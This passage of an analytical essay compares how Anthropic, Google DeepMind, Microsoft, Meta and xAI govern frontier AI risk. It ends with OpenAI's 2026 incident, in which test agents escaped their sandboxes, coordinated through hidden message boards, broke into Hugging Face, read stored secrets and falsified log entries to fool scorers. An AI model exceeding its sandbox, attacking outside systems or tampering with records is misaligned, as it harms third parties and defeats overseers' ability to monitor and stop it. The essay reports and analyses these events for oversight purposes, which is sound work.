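Twice the normal rate means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, which together give a ninefold improvement (3 × 3). Doubling that rate would require an 81-fold improvement in a single year (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

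METR, the independent evaluator, has twice disagreed with Anthropic about this danger. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) said Anthropic had not adequately supported the February report's conclusion that the risk was very low. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk was low, but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July.

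The disagreement was over a narrow margin. Anthropic had said publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the documents for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based this judgement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. On 9 November, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two judgements are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether the next Risk Report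 must have a full outside review, because the rule requiring one depends on whether a particular *model* has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic may continue after crossing the threshold, but it must pursue ambitious security research and assess its models' alignment systematically. It must also keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for signs of trouble. Finally, it must become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that, by the company's own assessment, it completed a version of that last goal, limited to chemical and biological weapons, in October, almost three months early.

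Outside reviewers have so far needed Anthropic's consent to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, although it made no redactions. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers advance faster. That concern is reasonable, but readers cannot check the removed evidence and must largely trust METR's judgement.

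### Reporting a breach of the policy

Staff can report a suspected breach under their own names or anonymously. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, found that anonymous reports go through an outside service called NAVEX, and that research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models also seem able to use it. Staff can choose who receives a report from options that include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

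Anthropic promises to investigate reported breaches promptly, correct any it confirms, and record each report and its findings. Every quarter it must update the board on these reports, including those it could not confirm. This makes it harder for managers to hide a report from the board by dismissing it as unfounded. Several unconfirmed reports about the same team may also reveal a problem that no single report proves. If a confirmed breach creates a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

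The policy forbids retaliation against people who make reports. It also forbids contracts that could stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) published revised reporting rules that added channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. These rules cover only the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI, Anthropic handled other misconduct, including some breaches of the law, under policies it had not published.

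About once a year, an outside firm or organisation must review whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. It does not judge whether the company made good decisions. In its own review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that it had completed one set of tests three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It thought both failures had posed minimal risk. A procedural reviewer could easily spot the missed deadline but might overlook the weak tests, which could make a dangerous model appear safe.

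### The decision to activate ASL-3 safeguards

Before 2026, Anthropic built its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards for increasingly capable models. ASL-2 was the ordinary standard and ASL-3 was stricter. From October 2024, Anthropic could keep a model at the lower level only if it made a positive case that the model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. Otherwise the model needed stronger safeguards, even without proof that it was dangerous.

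In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that there was a low risk of someone with a basic technical education using Claude Opus 4 to help make a chemical or biological weapon. It had not established that the risk was high, but it activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution and released the model with them in place.

The safeguards dealt with misuse and theft. Classifiers screened requests and answers for dangerous material, with exemptions for trusted users who had a legitimate need for it. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, or ways around such restrictions. It also strengthened security around the model's weights.

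By February 2026, Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous (Anthropic, 2026). More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. If Anthropic had waited for clear proof of danger, it might have released several more capable models without the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic also made its ASL-3 security standard easier to meet shortly before it needed to meet it. On 14 May 2025, the company decided that the standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that biological misuse was more likely to come from many users finding a jailbreak than from a few employees stealing the weights.

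Anthropic later said it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost. It therefore did not have to choose between a long delay to an important model and breaking its own policy. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic would add safeguards under uncertainty, but weaker evidence that it would have paused if the safeguards had not been ready.

### From a promise to pause to conditional commitments

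Anthropic has revised its policy often, and five of the nine versions took effect between February and July 2026.

| Version | Effective date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Introduced safety levels and a commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Required a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold and split the one for AI research in two |
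| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrowed the insider threats that ASL-3 security must cover |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the pause commitment and introduced Risk Reports and public safety goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gave the trust its powers over outside review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
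| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated research and restricted who sees fully unredacted reports |

Version 3.0 changed the most. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this with conditional commitments, which in version 3.4 apply in three situations:

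- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment lapses if it loses its lead.
- **All close competitors are safe.** If every developer with a highly capable model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and delay its models if necessary.
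- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but will not necessarily delay anything.

These commitments do not require a delay when a close competitor has a similarly capable model and poor safeguards. Anthropic thinks this situation is likely enough to prepare for, and commercial pressure to continue would be greatest then.

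Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective-action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If one company pauses to improve its safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. The company that pauses may also lose its ability to do useful safety research and influence the industry. A pause could therefore increase the overall risk, even if it made that company's own models safer.

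Anthropic also thought that the old policy was no longer practical. Evidence about dangerous capabilities was too ambiguous to persuade other companies and governments to act, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The strongest security might be impossible without government help, and the research organisation RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them, but believed this would defeat their purpose. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

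Critics think a promise to pause could help solve the collective-action problem. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, argued that the promise discouraged Anthropic from releasing a model without adequate safeguards, because breaking it would draw scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. An actual pause would be a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and could push others to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admitted an unacceptable risk but defended the release would not have that effect. Other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, might also use the change in Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own.

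Williams and Freund also thought that Anthropic could have kept more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as requiring the board to approve any model above a certain capability level, and that if collective action was really the problem, the company should have campaigned harder for regulation. They worried that Anthropic largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. A later change gives some support to this concern. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, but now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models might give significant help, but said they did not meet the new threshold.

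The old promise was weaker than many people believed. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second extended the exception to any competitor about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Partly for this reason, Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they concluded that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping one it would not follow. But dropping it also removed a useful obligation. Under the second version, Anthropic would have had to invoke the exception and press the US government to regulate, and now it can continue without doing either.

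On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) called a halt in development infeasible and undesirable, although he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He wanted the industry to slow down, and proposed laws that would require risk assessments, external evaluators inside companies and limits on the speed of AI's self-improvement.

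His proposals partly address the complaint that Anthropic had not pushed hard enough for regulation. The pause addresses the critics' concerns less directly, because a company that stops releasing models can still train them and use them internally. The pause also appears to depend on management's judgement. If it does, management can end it without asking the board or the trust.

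## Google DeepMind, Microsoft and how other developers compare

Google and Microsoft have neither a nonprofit board above their executives, as OpenAI does, nor a trust that appoints directors, as Anthropic does. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, is a unit of Google, a subsidiary of the publicly traded company Alphabet. The people who review Gemini therefore work for executives who also run a search engine and an advertising business. Microsoft built important products on OpenAI's models and reviewed those models through a board it shared with OpenAI.

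### Who approves a Gemini model

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the company's rules for severe risks, which cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the combined danger of automated AI research and misaligned models. Google published version 3.1 on 17 April, and it was still the newest version five months later, according to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026).

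Version 3.1 of Google's framework names no council, committee or officer. Before Google releases a model that has reached one of its capability thresholds, "the appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable. "Corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework. The governance chapter is one short paragraph, in which Google mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and says it has clearly defined everyone's responsibilities. Version 2.0, from February 2025, gave three examples of bodies that would approve the response to a warning: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council.

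Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, partly describes the company's internal review. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while other forums and expert reviews handle the many applications that Google builds on those models. A separate AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, advises on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The council's members are more senior than the forum's, but it only makes recommendations. Google's description of the forum omits who sits on it and who could overrule it.

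What needs approval depends on the danger and on how Google plans to use the model:

| Planned use | Approval needed if the model could help people misuse it? | Approval needed if the danger is automated AI research or misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Release outside Google | Yes | Yes |
| High-risk internal use, such as automating AI research | No | Yes |
| Other internal use | No | No |
| Further training and development | No | No |

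Google treats misuse as mainly an external problem because it thinks background checks and access restrictions deal with the risk from its own staff. A misaligned model could do harm without leaving the company, so high-risk internal uses need approval too. But Google can keep training a dangerous model without approval if it considers the model's weights secure enough. Google also makes no explicit promise to pause development.

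Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Google lets its reviewers consider competitors' models when judging the remaining risk of misuse. Google has no equivalent of OpenAI's public announcement or Anthropic's vote by the board and trust, so outsiders may never learn how much the comparison mattered.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the framework's new version, welcomed its lower thresholds and stronger security but called the governance chapter thin. It also criticised the framework for still relying on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. An employee who wanted to object to a launch, or a regulator asking who had approved one, would need to know which body was "appropriate", though Google may have good reasons not to list its committees, since large companies often rename and merge them.

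### How the alert thresholds work

Google uses three kinds of capability threshold. At a **Critical Capability Level**, a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping people with few resources to carry out a biological attack. A **Tracked Capability Level**, new in version 3.1, marks significant but less severe danger. An **alert threshold** is set just below a critical level, and a model that reaches it may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

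The gap between the alert and the critical level has to allow for progress between assessments. Suppose a model became critically dangerous at 80 points on some test, and models typically gained 10 points between full assessments. An alert at 75 would be too late, because a model that scored 74 today could reach 84 before anyone tested it again. The alert would have to be at 70 or below. Google has not published a formula like this, but it says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if faster progress makes the gap too small.

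The process works roughly like this:

1. Staff run "early warning evaluations", which test for specific dangers, before the first external release of a new frontier model. They give the model tools and extra computing power to get closer to what a capable user could achieve.
2. After further rounds of training, they compare the new version with the last one that had a full assessment. They repeat the assessment if the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting its risks.
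3. If a model reaches an alert threshold, experts work out how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response plan, usually involving stronger safeguards.
4. If it reaches the critical level, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. The governance function reviews this before release.

Google can skip the full assessment for a low-risk external release, such as a trial with a few trusted testers, but the governance function must still accept the risk. Google can also respond to an alert by moving the threshold if it decides that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable. This makes sense when an alert comes too early, but it also lets Google move the threshold when its own launch is at stake.

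For automated AI research, Google has better evidence than tests alone because it can look at whether AI is speeding up the company's own work. The first critical level applies when a model has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and the second when it can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. The first definition is weak because a model meets it only after the acceleration has happened, so the alert threshold has to provide all the advance warning.

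Google tracks a separate level for misalignment. A model reaches this level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can no longer rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Google then periodically reassesses the danger, including from high-risk internal use, and if necessary adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

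### What happened when the alerts went off

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind reported in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that the model's successor, Gemini 3 Pro, also reached it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set, but in a newer set of 13 it solved none from start to finish. Google concluded that the model was below the critical level and kept its safeguards in place. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*.

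The warning came before the critical level, as Google intended. But once several models in a row have set off the same alert, reviewers learn very little from another one. They then depend on harder tests to show how far models still are from the critical level, and a score of 0 out of 13 on those tests is reassuring only until a model starts solving some of them.

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google could not at first rule out that the model had reached the critical level. After further analysis, Google concluded that it had not. The company then revised its framework to put more weight on the harm a model would probably cause in the real world and less on its abilities in isolation. Under the new method, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it did significantly better than Deep Think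 on some biology tests.

Google had evidence for this judgement. Experts found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers were generally accurate but lacked the detail that people with few resources would need, and outside testers reached similar conclusions. Google also kept the safeguards as a precaution. However, Gemini 3 Pro stayed below an alert threshold that an earlier, less capable model had reached, and Google had changed its method between the two evaluations. If Google published both models' results under both methods, readers could see how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the new definition.

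Google has also held back a model. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that on 30 September 2026 Google said it would keep Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the general public for the time being. The following month, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described a programme for trusted users. It also reported that AI research had not accelerated significantly overall, although AI was automating some parts of the work. The restricted launch is good evidence that Google will limit access for safety reasons, but weaker evidence that the Launch Review forum would refuse a release that senior executives wanted.

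Those executives changed in the summer of 2026. Google moved its AI leadership to California to compete better with OpenAI and Anthropic. Demis Hassabis, who had run Google DeepMind, became its chairman with a strategic role, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge with a focus on delivering results quickly, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

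Later in August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that about 90 people working on AI responsibility would move from DeepMind to the department that handles public policy and lobbying. Some people at the company worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify dangers in new models.

One argument for the move is that the team would no longer report to the managers who build Gemini, which fits the Three Lines Model. But a lobbying department also has a reason to play down bad news, since its job includes persuading governments that Google's products are safe. The team will also need early access to unreleased models and to the engineers who understand them, which is harder to get from another part of the company.

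### Microsoft's two kinds of review

Microsoft reviews how people will use an AI system as well as what the model can do. Its Office of Responsible AI runs the first kind of review, which Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains through three categories:

- **Sensitive uses** could seriously affect people's opportunities in life, physical safety or human rights. Staff must notify the office and go through extra governance steps.
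- **Restricted uses** are subject to specific limits on development or deployment, which the office updates periodically.
- **Unsupported uses** are foreseeable ones that Microsoft did not design or test the system for, or that it advises customers to avoid.

Microsoft needs to review systems by both use and capability, because either review alone could miss a risky system. A tool that helps a bank decide who gets a loan would probably be a sensitive use, but a capability threshold would miss it if it ran on a small model. A very capable model might first appear in an ordinary product like a search engine, where the use alone raises few concerns. Microsoft (2023) also promised that, before it deployed a high-risk system, qualified experts from outside the product team would try to make the system misbehave.

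Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board for frontier models. In a submission to the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said the board's processes dated from 2021. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in other products. Microsoft gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that had gone through this process. It did not mention that Bing users in India had received results from an early version of GPT-4 in a test the board had not yet reviewed.

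### The test of GPT-4 in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the test public in June 2024, when he told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tried out the unreleased model in India in 2022 without the joint board's approval. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the newspaper published its article, he corrected himself and said that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He also said that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

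*The New Yorker* returned to the case in April 2026 with an investigation based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the magazine found that OpenAI had advised against the test, that Microsoft went ahead anyway, and that the users did not know what they were testing. Microsoft had already confirmed the most important fact, that the test began before the board had reviewed it. The claim that OpenAI objected rests on the magazine's reporting.

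Microsoft could break the rule requiring the board's approval, because it ran Bing and could send a model's answers to users without anyone at OpenAI having to act. To enforce the rule, OpenAI would have had to withhold the model until the board agreed or keep the technical means to cut off access. Either would have been awkward, because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power.

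A product team may also not think of a small trial as deployment, since companies constantly test changes on a fraction of their users. Google's current rule for trusted testers handles this better on paper, because someone must accept the risk before even a low-risk trial begins. The Indian users in Microsoft's trial would not have counted as trusted testers, though, because they had not been told about it. Approval afterwards could help Microsoft decide whether to continue, but it could not protect the people who had already taken part.

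Microsoft also missed some early warnings about its Bing chatbot. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that the company was testing the chatbot in India in November 2022, about three months before its US launch. One person complained on a Microsoft forum that the chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed", according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. A customer service representative replied that she did not quite understand and asked whether this was about Bing.

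After the launch, American users encountered the same hostility, and Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* inferred from the earlier tests that Microsoft had known about the flaws and launched anyway. The representative's reply suggests that the complaints may instead never have reached anyone who understood them. Either way, users had reported the problem in public, where anyone at Microsoft could read about it. The forum complaints may not have come from the same tests that Shaw described, so they are better evidence about Microsoft's handling of warnings than about GPT-4.

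### What Meta and xAI publish

Meta and xAI say less about who makes the decisions. Meta left the review of risk assessments to "senior-level decision-makers" without saying which ones. Its promise to halt development is clearer than Google's, however. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical risk level and not to release one at its high level, unless it could reduce the danger.

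In its 2025 framework, xAI planned to make specific employees responsible for specific risks. It also said it might temporarily shut down a system completely if keeping it running would unjustifiably increase the chance of a catastrophe. Few developers mention full shutdown so directly, but xAI did not commit to one or name who would decide. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so its managers answer to a parent company, as Google DeepMind's do.

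### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* systematically compared such promises in December 2025. Researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each score.

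The criteria fall into four groups. The table's "best of each" column shows the score a company would get if, for each criterion, it adopted the strongest practice any developer had promised.

| Group | What the researchers looked for | Median score | Best of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find known and unknown dangers and work out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
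| Risk analysis and evaluation | A stated limit on acceptable risk, with measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and continuing checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Clear decisions, independent challenge, audit and board oversight | 20% | 75% |

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could have improved a great deal by adopting practices that others already used.

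The gap was widest in governance. The governance criteria include whether each major risk has an owner, whether managers have a risk committee, and whether the company has a set procedure for deciding to go ahead or stop. These arrangements are ordinary in banks and power companies and do not depend on unsolved problems in AI research. Yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role, and the rest scored zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

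Even the leading companies did badly on some basic measures. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for unknown dangers. The researchers also worried about companies judging their risks against their competitors'. If each developer can point to another with weaker safeguards, standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

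The scores depend heavily on the choice of criteria. Someone who cared mainly about preventing biological attacks might prefer a company with excellent classifiers and a vague framework to one with a risk committee and poor classifiers. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they mostly recorded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The rankings are also out of date, because Anthropic dropped its promise to pause two months after the study appeared and Google added its governance chapter two months after that.

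A score of this kind can show whether a company has made a promise specific enough for others to notice if it is broken, but not whether the company keeps it. In 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board, agreed thresholds and a rule that review came before release, all of which would have earned points, but the Indian test became known only through a former employee and a newspaper. The delays Kolter described in court would not have affected OpenAI's score either, because the score is based on what the company has written down, not on how its board committee has used its power.

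## OpenAI's response to its agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a hard test of the company's arrangements for catching and stopping a dangerous model. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed log of events, and METR published its own investigation of the agents' behaviour. Readers can use the two reports to work out when most of the warnings appeared and what the company did about them.

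The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, isolated computers without direct internet access, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some of the tasks were probably impossible, but about 1,200 agents kept going and found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, gaining administrator-level access to parts of its systems and copying some private data and code.

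### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | During training, agents left each other messages on an improvised board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw one agent doing this | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
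| 26 June | Agents took administrator control of an internal software server | OpenAI's log shows no alert | None until 5 July |
| 27 June | Something scanned OpenAI's research network | A security monitoring tool, then responders, who traced the scan to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the server and it failed | A monitoring alert, then responders, who found that somebody had taken control of it | Staff took the server offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July |
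| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI's log shows no alert | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | Agents used credentials in OpenAI's research systems in unusual ways | The security monitoring tool | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

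The earliest warning came in late May, when a team saw unauthorised messages and unauthorised internet access, the two things that later made the attack possible. This information was not escalated any further, and OpenAI has not explained why. OpenAI also published two slightly different verdicts on the same day. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its shorter account for the public, says that they "should" have.

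On 27 June, the monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders correctly traced the scan to agents that were using the server as a message board and a route through the network. The mistake was letting the test continue. A plausible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so hostile activity can look like a sign that the test is working. But the agents had taken control of the server the day before the alert, and they kept it for another week.

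The response on 5 July was more forceful, but it addressed a security fault rather than the agents' behaviour. Staff fixed the weakness the agents had used and reported it to the software's maker. The leaders in charge still did not understand the significance of the message board, which other staff had now come across twice. They allowed the tests to resume with the same research model and many of the same impossible tasks. Within about a day, agents had found another way out.

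Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. The failure to act matters more for judging OpenAI's plans, because much of its response relies on better detection. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI tested the monitors on an attack it already understood, after improving their ability to recognise that kind of behaviour. An alert would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test, which the on-call staff did not do in June.

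### How OpenAI found out, and whom it told

Hugging Face ended the attack without help from OpenAI and announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, which did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. Some of the attacking agents ran on another internal model, from the same family as Astra. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had gained administrator control of a group of research computers and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool.

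The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of finding the connection, but nine days after the break-in began. OpenAI deserves credit for the quick notification. However, Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion and made it public, which made the connection much easier to find. A victim with weaker security might not have noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI would then have had to discover it from its own records.

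OpenAI has since changed how it handles alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. The most severe alerts go to security, safety and research staff at any hour, and these staff can end the experiment themselves. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This is an improvement, because uncertainty now leads to a pause instead of letting a test continue. An hour would also have been fast enough to matter in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first foothold on a Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of computers. However, the monitoring takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put it at about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored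 models.

In August, OpenAI was still deciding which kinds of behaviour counted as severe, who could pause or restart activity, and who had to notify outsiders. It intended to add these rules to its existing incident response plan. It was also building a system to end tests automatically when nobody answered an alert.

### What METR could check

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on their main message board. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

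The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation, its repair plans and the 19 July attack on its systems. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the investigators had not seen OpenAI's technical report before publication. Almost everything known about which staff noticed the warnings and how they responded therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

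OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where it noted otherwise. It took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its editing decisions, but it stood by its findings.

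The investigators also had so much material that they had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often accepted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive.

METR's findings, though limited, differ from OpenAI's in ways that affect monitoring. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that cheated by looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's shorter account of 26 August is closer to METR's view. If METR is right, protecting the answers to a test would not be enough, because agents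 may also try to interfere with the scoring and the records of their work.

OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed to manipulate records of the agents' actions affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR found that agents had successfully falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the cases it found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. These statements could both be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different log from the transcripts METR received, but neither organisation explains the discrepancy. Greenblatt reported that the agents were usually trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. That is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but an investigator who relied on a false entry would still be misled.

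METR also noticed that a large share of the agents stopped at the same time during the attack, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. This does not appear in OpenAI's log. By early that day, all 11 agents that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had also stopped. METR thought an outside process had probably ended them, but did not know what it was. If someone at OpenAI stopped them because of their behaviour, that person knew about the problem a week before the alert of 19 July. An ordinary technical failure could also explain it. OpenAI should be able to determine the cause from its own system records.

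### Quarantining the research model

OpenAI took several days to shut down the research model completely. By 23 July, staff had reported ending all work that used the model's family and had locked down its weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On 28 July, it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access.

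The next day, staff found another version from the same family and shut it down. It had been handling little traffic, which may be why they had missed it. A company that trains models continuously may have many saved versions, copies and derivatives, and it needs a complete list of them before a quarantine can work. OpenAI eventually moved the versions it had found into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

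The quarantine also made the model harder to study. METR could not query it, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not either. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but could not test whether they would do it again or go further in other circumstances. Keeping a dangerous model away from ordinary research is sensible, but a quarantine could still give a few investigators a secure way to run it.

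### Two rounds of training pauses

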